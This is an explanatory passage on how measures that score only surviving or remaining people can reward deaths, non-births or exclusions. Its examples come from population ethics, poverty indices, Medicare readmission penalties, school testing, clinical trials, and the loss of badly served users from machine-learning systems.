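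Leximin needs an extra rule for populations of different sizes, since one list of people runs out before the other. One solution is to fill the shorter list with zeros, as if people who don't exist had neutral lives. The village without its poorest member then has a worst entry of 0 instead of 2, so leximin no longer prefers that this person never be born. Pivato's *Rank-additive Population Axiology* studies this choice for a family of rules that weight people by rank. When these rules assign zero to people who don't exist, adding a good life always makes things better and adding a bad life always makes them worse. Neither is guaranteed when the rules consider only people who exist.

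### Setting a critical level

Many people think creating someone is neither good nor bad, provided it doesn't affect anyone else. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines how hard it is to build a consistent theory on this intuition. Suppose adding a villager with a lifetime welfare of 8 left the village exactly as good as before, and adding the same villager with a lifetime welfare of 12 did too. The two enlarged villages would then be equally good, although one person is better off in the second and nobody is worse off. So for any given population, adding a person can be exactly neutral at only one level of welfare.

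Critical-level utilitarianism uses the same critical level for every population, while average utilitarianism uses the existing average. Under average utilitarianism, the value of a new life therefore depends on people it has nothing to do with. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who can either spend money on treatment for a disabled child or have a second child and spend the money on that one. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago, but which choice is better can depend on how well off he was.

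| | Parent | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first child | 6 | 5 | – |
| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Euclid's lifetime welfare can change which option has the higher average, even though nothing the parent does can affect Euclid. If his lifetime welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 with treatment and 4 with a second child, so treatment is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having a second child is better.

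The axiom of existence independence rules this out. It says that the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on whether people who would be equally well off in both ever exist. Total and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy the axiom because such a person, Euclid for example, adds the same amount to the value of each outcome. The axiom also removes the difficulty that led Kanbur and Mukherjee to set a normative lifespan. People who died in the Middle Ages cancel out of every comparison, so nobody has to decide whether to count them.

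Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, show how few rules satisfy existence independence together with four other conditions:

- It doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare.
- If the same people exist in two outcomes and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that outcome is better. Economists call this strong Pareto.
- Small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
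- At least one population has a critical level.

Any rule that satisfies all five conditions has the form Σ [g(u_i) − g(c)], where c is a fixed critical level and g is an increasing function. If g flattens out at higher levels of welfare, the rule gives priority to the worse-off. Leximin breaks the third condition, since a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to everyone else.

An earlier paper, *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995), derives the same family of rules from an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. The axiom concerns people whose lives are already over and whose welfare no available choice can change. Despite its name, it doesn't permit a measure to ignore deaths that a policy would cause, because those people are still alive when the government chooses the policy.

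Two further axioms restrict the critical level. The negative expansion principle requires that adding a person with a life below neutral always makes things worse, so critical levels can't be negative. Average utilitarianism violates this principle. If two people have a lifetime welfare of 6 and −14, adding a third with −2 raises the average from −4 to about −3.3. Pareto plus requires that adding a person with a life above neutral always makes things better, so critical levels can't be positive. A rule of the form above that satisfies both axioms must have a critical level of 0, which gives total utilitarianism (or a version that gives priority to the worse-off).

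Blackorby and colleagues reject Pareto plus because it seems to give interests to people who don't exist. They prefer a positive critical level, and they correct the common misunderstanding that a person below that level would be better dead. In the table, where the critical level is 5, the death at 40 of the villager on 2 lowers the score from 106 to 105. The score rises, to 109, only if that villager is never born.

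This is only true if the statistician applies the critical level to whole lives. If they instead subtracted 5 from each living person's welfare every year and added up the results, the poorest villager would contribute −3 a year, and the total would rise as soon as that villager died. A programme that sets a minimum yearly benefit per person and adds up the differences has the same flaw.

### The repugnant conclusion

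Total utilitarianism implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Ten people with a lifetime welfare of 20 each have a total of 200, while 2,001 people with 0.1 each have a total of 200.1. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this implication the repugnant conclusion.

It doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Blackorby and colleagues prove that a rule reaches the repugnant conclusion if it satisfies Pareto plus, ignores who has which welfare, never counts equal sharing of the same total as worse, and prefers everyone to be better off when all are equal. The proof takes three steps, shown here for ten people on 20:

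1. Add 400 people with a lifetime welfare of 0.5. By Pareto plus, this is an improvement.
2. Share the total of 400 equally among all 410 people, which gives each about 0.98. This is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 1. This is better.

So 410 people on 1 are better than ten on 20, and the same steps work for any positive level, however low.

### The sadistic conclusion and other prices

Rules with a positive critical level avoid the repugnant conclusion but lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add a few people with bad lives than a larger number with lives worth living. With a critical level of 5, adding one person with a lifetime welfare of −10 lowers the score by 15, while adding ten people with a welfare of 3 each lowers it by 20.

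Average utilitarianism has the same problem. In the village, adding the one miserable person lowers the average from 15.6 to 13.3, while adding the ten others instead lowers it to 9.3. Blackorby and colleagues define the sadistic conclusion more narrowly, comparing whole populations of bad lives with whole populations of good ones. Under their definition, average utilitarianism avoids the sadistic conclusion but critical-level utilitarianism doesn't.

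Average utilitarianism also gives no weight to numbers. A world with one extremely happy person is better than a world with billions who are very slightly less happy. It can handle risk badly too, even when every possible life is good. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) discusses an objection of this kind by Gustafsson and Spears. Suppose Bob is certain to exist, and a coin toss decides whether nine other people exist as well. A government can choose between two policies, which make no difference to the nine:

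| | Bob's welfare if he is alone | Bob's welfare if the others exist |
|---|---|---|
| Policy F | 5 | 1 |
| Policy G | 2 | 6 |

Policy G is clearly better for Bob, who has even chances of 2 or 6 instead of 1 or 5. But average welfare is 3 higher under Policy F if Bob exists alone. If the others exist too, Bob's welfare counts for only a tenth of the average, so the average is only 0.5 lower under F. Expected average welfare is therefore higher under F.

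Maximin and the basic form of leximin are even more restrictive about births than average utilitarianism. If everyone had a lifetime welfare of 1,000, the birth of a person with 900 would make the outcome worse under all three rules. Large enough gains for everyone else would reverse that result under average utilitarianism, but not under maximin or this form of leximin.

### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

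R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarianism would require a ruler to destroy humanity if the ruler had a weapon that could do so instantly and painlessly. Nobody would suffer again, and the rule gives no weight to the lost happiness. The village would get the highest possible score, 0, if it were empty.

A milder version counts only lives that are bad overall. Under this version, the early death of the villager on 2 is no longer an improvement, because that life is above neutral. But destroying the world is still an improvement if some future lives would be bad, because good lives count for nothing and so can't outweigh the bad ones.

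In *The World Destruction Argument* (2021), Simon Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar implication, since it would require killing everyone if beings with more total welfare could replace them. For example, if the poorest villager dies at 40 and a child with a lifetime welfare of 3 is born as a result, the village's total welfare rises from 156 to 158. With a critical level of 5, the score falls from 106 to 103, but it would rise if the child's lifetime welfare were 20.

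Knutsson's reply gives negative utilitarians a good answer to critics who prefer total utilitarianism, but it doesn't make either theory's implication about killing acceptable. The implications also differ in practice, because total utilitarianism approves of killing only if enough welfare replaces what is lost. Negative utilitarianism requires no replacement, so its score is much simpler to raise by killing.

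### Why no rule avoids every problem

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that the search for a rule without such implications can't fully succeed. Suppose a rule depends only on people's welfare and satisfies three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
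- Adding enough people with very good lives, along with one person whose life is slightly bad, is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.

Any rule for comparing populations of different sizes must imply the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or what Arrhenius called the anti-egalitarian conclusion, that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare.

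Blackorby and colleagues also show that, given their basic axioms, no rule can have non-negative critical levels, avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion (in the narrower form), and rank populations independently of the welfare of unaffected people. They construct a rule that gives up only this independence. It uses the critical-level formula when a population's average welfare is above the critical level, average welfare when the average is between 0 and the critical level, and total welfare when the average is at or below 0. Under this rule, the parent's best choice can again depend on Euclid's welfare.

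For decades, many researchers treated avoiding the repugnant conclusion as a requirement for any acceptable theory. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and social scientists published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, which holds that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies this conclusion, particularly since every known theory that avoids it has serious drawbacks. They didn't agree that the conclusion is true or that total utilitarianism is correct. The statement matters for anyone designing a welfare score because the repugnant conclusion is the main objection to the only rule in the table that doesn't reward preventing good lives.

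### Poverty indices face the same choice

A sum of poverty scores ignores everything above the poverty line, so it resembles negative utilitarianism with the poverty line in place of the neutral level. The FGT measures divide that sum by the number of people, just as average utilitarianism divides total welfare.

Subramanian shows that poverty measures reproduce some of Parfit's problems. In a population of 100 with a poverty line of 10, the squared gap is 0.01 if one person has nothing and the other 99 are exactly at the line. It is also 0.01 if all 100 have an income of 9. Most people would find the second situation far less troubling, but many mild shortfalls can produce the same squared gap as one person's destitution.

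Dividing by the population also means that measured poverty falls when people who aren't poor arrive. In the last column of the table, ten newcomers arrive and the income of one of the original villagers falls from 20 to 5.

| Measure | Village of ten | Four newcomers on 20 | Ten newcomers on 20, and one villager falls to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio | 30% | 21.4% | 20% |
| Poverty gap | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
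| Squared gap | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Number of poor people | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.09 |

Four newcomers lower the headcount ratio slightly more than the death of the poorest villager does. In the last column, all three averages improve even though more people are poor and no poor person has gained anything.

Hassoun gives a similar example for the Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index, a later version of Sen's measure. When one person in a population of six falls below the poverty line and two people who aren't poor arrive, the index drops from 0.417 to 0.371. Hassoun (2014), in *An Aspect of Variable Population Poverty Comparisons*, concludes that the standard indices need more justification before governments use them to set targets or track progress.

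Defenders of poverty rates reply that the share of poor people matters because it gives the chance that a person in the population is poor. Hassoun accepts that someone who didn't know who they would be might choose the society with the lower share. But that choice concerns how poor a society is, not how much poverty it contains. Poverty may also be easier to relieve in a country with many rich people, even if none of it has been relieved.

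### Axioms for growing populations

Several plausible axioms for poverty indices conflict once populations can change size:

- *Replication invariance*: merging identical populations leaves measured poverty unchanged.
- *Poverty growth*: adding a poor person raises it.
- *Non-poverty growth*: adding someone who isn't poor lowers it.
- *Population focus*: adding someone who isn't poor leaves it unchanged.

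Kundu and Smith proved in 1983 that no index can satisfy both growth axioms together with Sen's transfer axiom. The conflict appears when a newcomer joins a group that includes a poor person with income a:

1. If the newcomer is exactly at the poverty line, the index must fall, by non-poverty growth.
2. If the newcomer is a penny below the line, the index must rise instead, by poverty growth.
3. If the poor person then gives the newcomer that penny, the index must rise again, by the transfer axiom.

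The first and third cases both end with a newcomer at the line, and differ only in that the poor person has a penny less in the third. Yet the index is below its original value in the first case and above it in the third. The same argument works for any amount smaller than a penny, so the index must jump as soon as this person's income drops below a. It must also jump at every other income below the line. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many such incomes, and an index that always falls as income rises can jump at only countably many of them.

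The three axioms don't conflict if a ranking can use two numbers. For example, a statistician could rank populations by the sum of squared shortfalls and break ties in favour of the one with more people who aren't poor. This ranking satisfies all three axioms, but no single index can represent it.

In a paper also published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2006, Chakravarty and colleagues leave out replication invariance and assume neither growth axiom. From axioms about income, continuity and the way groups combine, they derive the index described earlier, in which the weight on population size, c, determines which view of poverty the index follows. If two copies of the village merge, the version with squared shortfalls and c·log(1 + n) rises when c is below about 1.3 and falls when c is above it. The index is consistent with Kundu and Smith's theorem because it violates poverty growth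 for people just under the line. At c = 1, for instance, a newcomer with an income of 8 lowers measured poverty in the village.

Hassoun and Subramanian (2012), in *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons*, show that replication invariance, which economists generally consider harmless, also conflicts with other plausible axioms. One of their results concerns population focus and monotonicity (the axiom that a rise in a poor person's income lowers poverty). Three tiny populations are enough to show the conflict:

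- X has one person, with an income of 2.
- Y has two people, both with an income of 2.
- Z has two people, one with an income of 2 and one with 20.

By replication invariance, X and Y are equally poor. By monotonicity, Z is less poor than Y and therefore less poor than X. But Z is X with an extra person who isn't poor, so by population focus the two should be equally poor. The conflict remains if Hassoun's weaker "no mere addition" axiom replaces population focus. Adding people who aren't poor can therefore lower measured poverty under any index that satisfies replication invariance and monotonicity.

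Subramanian traces the problem to an inconsistency in standard measures. They ignore the incomes of people above the poverty line, on the grounds that poverty concerns only the poor, but they still count the number of these people. A consistent measure would either ignore both or include both. Until economists agree on which, Subramanian recommends publishing the number of poor people alongside their share of the population.

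### Ruling out gains from death and from non-birth

Strong Pareto, applied to the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, prevents a measure from improving just because someone poor dies. If the poorest villager dies at 40 instead of living longer, the same ten people have existed, one is worse off and nobody is better off, so the outcome is worse. Average, total and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy this axiom, and so does leximin. Maximin satisfies only a weaker version, in which such a death never improves the score but may leave it unchanged. The axiom doesn't stop a snapshot score from improving, because it only compares outcomes with the same people, and a snapshot has one person fewer after the death.

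Strong Pareto doesn't apply when a death benefits others. In the village council's choice between medicine and a supplement, or when a newborn replaces someone who dies, the result depends on how the rule weighs one person's loss against other people's gains.

To rule out gains from non-birth as well, at least for lives above neutral, a rule needs Pareto plus, the principle that adding such a life without affecting anyone else is an improvement. Existence independence isn't enough. Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies it, yet under that rule it would still be better if the villager on 2 had never been born. Blackorby and colleagues' theorem shows that a rule satisfying Pareto plus must either imply the repugnant conclusion or violate something equally basic, such as the principle that sharing the same total equally is never worse.

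A poverty index that satisfies Pareto plus for poor people no longer measures poverty in the usual sense. If preventing a poor person's birth must never lower measured poverty, then adding a poor person must never raise it, which contradicts the poverty growth axiom. An agency can avoid this conflict by fixing the group in advance, for example by following everyone born before a certain date. Later births then can't affect the score, but the agency also can't use the score to choose between policies that change who is born.

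Poverty-adjusted life expectancy can rise when a poor person is never born, because it is an average over newborns. In the earlier example, where a poor person lives for one year and someone who is never poor lives for two, the average is 1.125 years at θ = 0.75. If the poor person is never born, it rises to 2. Adding up the years instead of averaging them reverses the result, because the total is 2.25 if both people are born and 2 if the poor person is not. A government judged on that total would gain nothing by preventing births among the poor, but it could raise its score by encouraging more children to be born into poverty.

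## What hospitals, schools and clinical trials show about scoring only those who remain

Hospitals, schools and clinical trials often compute scores from only some of the people they started with. Staff can game such a score by removing people who would lower it. The score can also be biased without anyone intending it, when those same people drop out, usually because they die. Schools provide the clearest evidence of gaming, and clinical trials provide the clearest evidence of bias. Penalties for hospital readmissions have involved both, and researchers still disagree about whether the penalties increased deaths.

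### Penalising hospitals for patients who come back

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals less if too many of their patients return within 30 days of discharge. Congress created this penalty, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, in 2010. It took effect in October 2012, initially for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty is 3% of a hospital's base payments, according to *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. In 2018, 81% of hospitals lost money to the penalty, $217,000 each on average. One excess readmission for heart failure cost a hospital almost five times as much as the original admission.

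A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so the formula scores the death the same as a full recovery. The patient stays in the denominator with the best possible score, like a poor person who dies and is assigned a fictitious income above the poverty line.

Between 2010 and 2016, readmission rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. Better care after discharge would lower readmissions, but so would emergency departments sending home people who needed to be admitted.

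### The dispute over deaths

Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, studied 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% after the penalties began. Deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year from 31.3% to 36.3%.

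These hospitals had volunteered for a registry and may not have been typical. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* by using 8.3 million hospitalisations from across Medicare's traditional, government-run plan. They divided the decade from April 2005 into four equal periods, two before the programme, one after its announcement and one after the penalties began. The table shows how much mortality in the 30 days after discharge rose from each period to the next, in percentage points.

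| Change between periods | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| After the announcement | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| After the penalties began | 0.52 | 0.44 |

For heart failure, the last increase is 0.25 percentage points larger than the one before the programme, or about one extra death for every 400 patients discharged. There was no such pattern for heart attacks. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, which could be because hospitals were turning sick people away or because more dying patients chose to go home. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions.

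Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, analysed 9.2 million hospitalisations from the same Medicare plan and found no evidence of harm. They fitted a trend line to monthly death rates and let its slope change in April 2010, just after the announcement, and in October 2012. Readmissions turned sharply downwards in 2010. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, and that trend didn't change significantly at either date.

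The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimate that the monthly rise in heart failure deaths steepened by 0.006 percentage points after the announcement, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Over 30 months, a steepening of 0.006 raises average mortality by about 0.09 points, and the interval's upper limit of 0.015 raises it by about 0.22. Wadhera and colleagues' estimate for the same change is 0.22, at the upper end of that range. Both studies agree that deaths after discharge were increasing before the programme existed, but they disagree about a small acceleration in that increase.

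Mortality after discharge also scores only those who remain, because it excludes everyone who died in hospital. It rises if a hospital keeps more of its sickest patients alive until discharge or sends dying patients home sooner. Between 2006 and 2014, heart failure deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% of patients, while deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. The fall is less than half the size of the rise, so a change in where people died can explain only part of the rise.

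MedPAC therefore counted deaths from admission until 30 days after discharge. The raw death rate for heart failure still increased, but the risk-adjusted rate fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016. The commission attributes the difference to hospitals admitting fewer mild cases. Heart failure admissions per person dropped by 14%, which left a sicker group in hospital. Hospitals had also started recording more diagnoses, which makes patients look sicker and adjusted mortality look lower. But at least some of the increase in severity was real, because patients admitted in 2016 used intensive care more and were less likely to go home without further care.

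Hospice use, which doubled among patients in the registry study between 2010 and 2014, further complicates the comparison. When Gupta and colleagues excluded hospice patients, the increase in 30-day deaths was no longer statistically significant, although a smaller increase in one-year deaths remained.

MedPAC also checked whether the hospitals that cut readmissions most had the worst mortality trends, and found that they didn't. Larger cuts went with slightly better mortality trends, but the correlation was close to zero (0.066). This test would miss a hospital that turned patients away and still failed to lower its readmission rate.

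To better isolate the effect of the penalty, the economist Atul Gupta compared hospitals that had more to lose from it with hospitals that had less. In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), he attributed two-thirds of the drop in readmissions to the penalty. About half of the drop came from better care, and the rest from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. Deaths from heart attacks also fell.

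An earlier version, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), shows how the selection worked. When patients came back to the emergency department within 30 days, hospitals became much less likely to readmit those they had originally treated, whose readmission would count against them, but no less likely to admit patients whom another hospital had treated. They often kept their own patients under "observation", which is hospital care without formal admission. MedPAC had found that observation stays grew about as fast for conditions outside the programme and concluded that the penalty was not the main cause. Comparing patients in the same emergency department is a sharper test, and the difference in treatment is hard to explain except as a response to the penalty.

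So hospitals did game the readmission rate. The evidence doesn't show that this raised mortality overall, though the gaming could still have harmed particular patients. More recent data suggest that the period after discharge deserves attention whatever the penalty's effect. In *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Vohra, Moghtaderi and colleagues (2024) followed 1.26 million people after a first hospitalisation for heart failure between 2008 and 2018. Deaths in hospital fell substantially, while deaths after discharge fell little or not at all.

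### When saving patients makes a hospital look worse

Readmission rates can mislead even if every hospital is honest. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients, ten of them very frail. At both, half of the frail patients who survive are readmitted, as are a tenth of the others. The better hospital saves everyone and readmits 14 of its 100 patients. At the worse one, eight of the frail patients die and ten of the remaining 92 are readmitted, so its readmission rate is 11%, compared with 14% at the better hospital.

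Risk adjustment would correct this if records showed who was frail, but they often don't. Laudicella, Li Donni and Smith (2013), in *Hospital readmission rates*, found evidence of this bias in English data on 290,000 older people admitted with a broken hip. They corrected for it by modelling survival and readmission together, so a hospital's readmission rate accounts for how many of its patients lived long enough to return.

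A simpler fix is to count death or readmission as a single bad outcome. Glance, Li and Dick (2017) ranked New York State hospitals this way in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*. In the example, the better hospital then scores 14% and the worse one 18%. But the composite gives death and readmission the same weight, so a hospital's score doesn't improve when it saves a patient who is later readmitted. *Evaluation of hospital outcomes* instead ranks death, readmission and a long stay by severity, and reports that this ranking distinguishes between hospitals at least as reliably as any of the three outcomes alone.

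Medicare's readmission penalty does not count deaths. Medicare scores mortality in a separate programme, which withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. According to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of new rules from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the penalty will include readmissions after sepsis from fiscal year 2030. Sepsis kills a large share of the people who develop it, so leaving out deaths could matter more there than for most conditions.

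Another recent change adds patients who were missing for administrative reasons. The programme originally counted only people in traditional Medicare and left out those in Medicare Advantage, the alternative run by private insurers. Advantage members tend to be healthier, so hospitals that treat many of them were judged on the unusually sick patients who remained. University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* reports that leaving out Advantage members shifted nearly $300 million a year in penalties between hospitals, more than half of the total. Advantage's share of Medicare members had grown from 29% in 2012 to 54%, so the programme missed a growing share of patients even though no hospital had removed anyone from the count.

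Medicare is now adding these patients and shortening the measurement period from three years to two, according to RISE Health's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*. The measure will include more living patients, but the penalty will treat patients who die the same way as before.

### Pupils missing on test day

Schools have more control than hospitals over who is counted. The pass rate rises when a school sends a weak pupil home on test day, just as the poverty rate falls when a poor villager dies.

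*Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), by the economist David Figlio, examined whether Florida schools used suspensions to keep low-scoring pupils from taking the state test. Low-scoring pupils may misbehave more, so Figlio compared pupils suspended over the same incident. He used 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils who both had test scores from the previous year. Schools gave the lower-scoring pupil a longer suspension throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the test. Different roles in a fight, or worse disciplinary records among weaker pupils, might explain a year-round gap, but not why it widened during testing only in the tested grades.

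Schools can also exempt pupils from a test by reclassifying them. In Texas in the 1990s, a school's rating depended on the pass rates of separate groups of pupils, including ethnic groups and those from poor families. Exempting a weak pupil therefore helped some schools far more than others, depending on which group was lowering the rating. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used these differences in *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006) and found a moderate amount of strategic exemption, though most exemptions would presumably have happened anyway. They compared how exemption rates changed for different groups within the same school, so a general rise in diagnoses of learning disabilities is unlikely to explain the result.

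Julian Vasquez Heilig and Linda Darling-Hammond describe more drastic exclusion in one large urban district in *Accountability Texas-Style* (2008). Elementary schools disproportionately kept low achievers out of the state test through special-education and language exemptions, and the gains on that test did not appear on another test that carried no consequences for schools. In high schools, scores on the tenth-grade state test rose as sharply more pupils repeated ninth grade or disappeared from the records.

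This evidence is weaker on cause. Drilling pupils for one test also produces gains that don't carry over to another. Schools may hold pupils back because they believe it helps the pupils, and some of the pupils who disappeared had probably moved away. Migration causes the same problem for poverty measures. Interviews with staff and pupils supported the view that schools were excluding pupils on purpose, but evidence from a single district can't show how common this was.

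US law limits how much a school can raise its pass rate through absences. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, a state must divide the number of pupils who pass by at least 95% of the pupils who should have taken the test, so absentees beyond 5% count as failing. In a school with 1,000 pupils, 700 of whom would pass, keeping 50 pupils who would fail at home raises the pass rate from 70% to 73.7%. Keeping another 50 at home has no further effect, because the denominator stays at 950. The limit doesn't apply to pupils who leave the school altogether, because they are no longer counted in the denominator.

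### Trials in which patients die before the result

In a clinical trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the groups are comparable at the start. If some patients die before the outcome is measured, the survivors in each group may no longer be comparable. Statisticians call this truncation by death. A patient who dies within six months of treatment has no six-month walking speed, whereas a lost questionnaire had answers that researchers simply don't have.

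Scoring only the patients who remain can bias a trial so that a treatment that saves lives looks harmful, even if nobody removes a patient. A sponsor could also exploit this bias by choosing to measure a convenient outcome.

Suppose ten intensive-care patients are observed for 28 days. With a new drug, all ten survive. Three of them breathe without a ventilator for 2, 6 and 8 days, and the other seven for 20 days each, the same numbers as the villagers' incomes. With ordinary care, the sickest patient dies on day 3 while still on the ventilator, and the other nine do exactly as well as with the drug.

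| Measure | Ordinary care | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Average days on a ventilator, everyone | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| Average days on a ventilator, survivors | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Average ventilator-free days, with death scored as 0 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Average days on a ventilator, the nine who survive either way | 10.9 | 10.9 |

The drug saves a life and harms nobody, yet it seems to keep patients on the ventilator for longer.

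### Scoring death as the worst outcome

Using ventilator-free days corrects the direction of the result. This usually means counting the days, out of 28, that a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator, and giving a score of 0 to anyone who dies. By this measure, the drug in the example does better, but only by 0.2 days, because the patient it saves adds just two ventilator-free days.

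The main weakness of such a composite is that death lowers the score least for the sickest patients, and not at all for someone who would have spent all 28 days on the ventilator. Suppose all ten patients would survive with ordinary care, and a different drug kills the sickest one but gets each of the others off the ventilator a day sooner. Average ventilator-free days rise from 15.6 to 16.3. As with the village council's choice between medicine and a supplement, scoring death as bad doesn't guarantee that a death will outweigh small benefits to many people.

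Researchers sometimes avoid averages by ranking death below every other result and comparing each patient in one group with each patient in the other. The patient with the better result wins the pair. Patients on the harmful drug still win 75 of the 100 pairs and lose 25. Ranking death last only decides the pairs in which one patient died and the other lived, and most pairs consist of two living patients.

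Counting days alive and out of hospital works in a similar way and would nearly fix the readmission penalty. In one version, which covers the 30 days after discharge, a patient who spends five of them back in hospital scores 25, while one who dies at home on day 10 scores 10. A hospital would no longer get a better score when a patient died instead of coming back. But a sick person whom the hospital turned away, and who suffered at home and survived, would still score the full 30.

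Jain, Peled and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Estimands and Estimates of Hospitalization Rates in Health Economics*, argue that a day outside hospital is not necessarily a healthy day, since people may be ill at home while they wait for care. They therefore treat the share of the year spent out of hospital as an upper limit on healthy time, which is 1 − l/365 for a patient who spends l days in hospital.

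This limit is too high when a patient dies during the year. For a patient who spends ten days in hospital and dies on day 100, the formula gives 97%, because it doesn't subtract the 265 days after the death. Jain and colleagues also give a stricter version that is right for patients who die, (d − l)/365, where d is the number of days researchers observed the patient. In this example it gives 25%.

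### Comparing people who would survive either way

Researchers can instead ask what a treatment does for patients who would survive with or without it. Statisticians call the average effect on these patients the survivor average causal effect. In the example, they are the nine less sick patients, and the drug makes no difference to their time on the ventilator. Deaths can't distort this comparison because they don't change which patients it includes.

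Nobody can tell who belongs to the group, because a trial shows how each patient fared with only one treatment. All ten patients given the drug are alive, but nothing identifies the one who would have died with ordinary care.

If the drug never kills anyone, the survival rates show how many patients would live with or without it. With ordinary care 90% survive, so nine of the ten patients on the drug would have lived anyway. Their average time on the ventilator is lowest, at 10.9 days, if the drug saved the patient who needed 26 days, and highest, at 12.9 days, if it saved one of those who needed 8. Survivors of ordinary care averaged 10.9 days, so the drug adds between zero and two days. Researchers can narrow this range only by making assumptions about which patients the drug saved, and the trial can't fully test those assumptions.

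A doctor can't identify these patients in advance either, so the result is of limited help in deciding whom to treat. It also doesn't count any lives the drug saves, so it must always appear alongside the number of deaths.

### Reporting deaths separately

Most trials report mortality, and many add the results for survivors. This makes the trade-off visible, but the survivor results are still biased. In the example, a reader would see one fewer death and 1.5 more days on the ventilator, and might conclude that the drug has a drawback when it has none.

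Rates that count events only while patients are alive can have the same fault. Researchers usually calculate a hospital admission rate by dividing total admissions by total patient-years of observation. If nine patients each have one admission a year and a tenth has five, the rate is 1.4 admissions per patient-year. If the tenth dies after a fifth of the year, having had one admission, the rate drops to ten admissions in 9.2 patient-years, or 1.09.

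Jain and colleagues propose calculating a rate for each patient and averaging the rates. The tenth patient's single admission in a fifth of a year still counts as five a year, so the average stays at 1.4. But patients who die very early can dominate the average. A patient who dies a week after a single admission counts as having 52 a year.

Regulators allow more than one solution. Their main guidance is *ICH E9(R1)*, which the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and companies, adopted in 2019. It requires researchers to state in advance exactly which effect they want to estimate and how they will handle events that interfere with it. The guidance describes five strategies. One is to use the later measurement regardless of what happened, which the guidance rules out for deaths because no later measurement exists.

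The other four closely resemble fixes proposed for poverty measures. Researchers can count death as part of the outcome, use only what happened before death, or compare only the patients who would survive under either treatment. They can also estimate what the dead would have scored had they lived, but this raises the same objection as assigning a fictitious income to someone too poor to survive. The guidance warns against assuming that the patients who survived are the ones who would have survived under either treatment. When a treatment is meant only to relieve the symptoms of dying patients, the guidance accepts measuring symptoms up to death. This works for a painkiller that doesn't affect how long patients live, but it would favour one that made them die before their worst symptoms began.

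## Learning systems that lose the people they serve worst

Someone who gives up on a speech recogniser that can't understand their accent disappears from the company's user statistics and from the data its engineers use to train the next version. That version then tends to work worse for other people with the same accent.

### When badly served users leave

Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where loss measures how bad its errors are. A group that makes up a tenth of the users accounts for only a tenth of the average, so a model can do well on average and still serve that group badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this representation disparity. They show that it can grow over time, because badly served users are more likely to leave. In their model, the size of a group changes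 from one round of training to the next as follows:

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) × ν(R_k) + b_k

Here λ_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, R_k is the group's average loss, ν(R_k) is the share of its users who stay given that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers. After each round, engineers retrain the model on data from its current users. If a minority group shrinks, it counts for less in the average loss across all users, so its own loss rises and more of its members leave.

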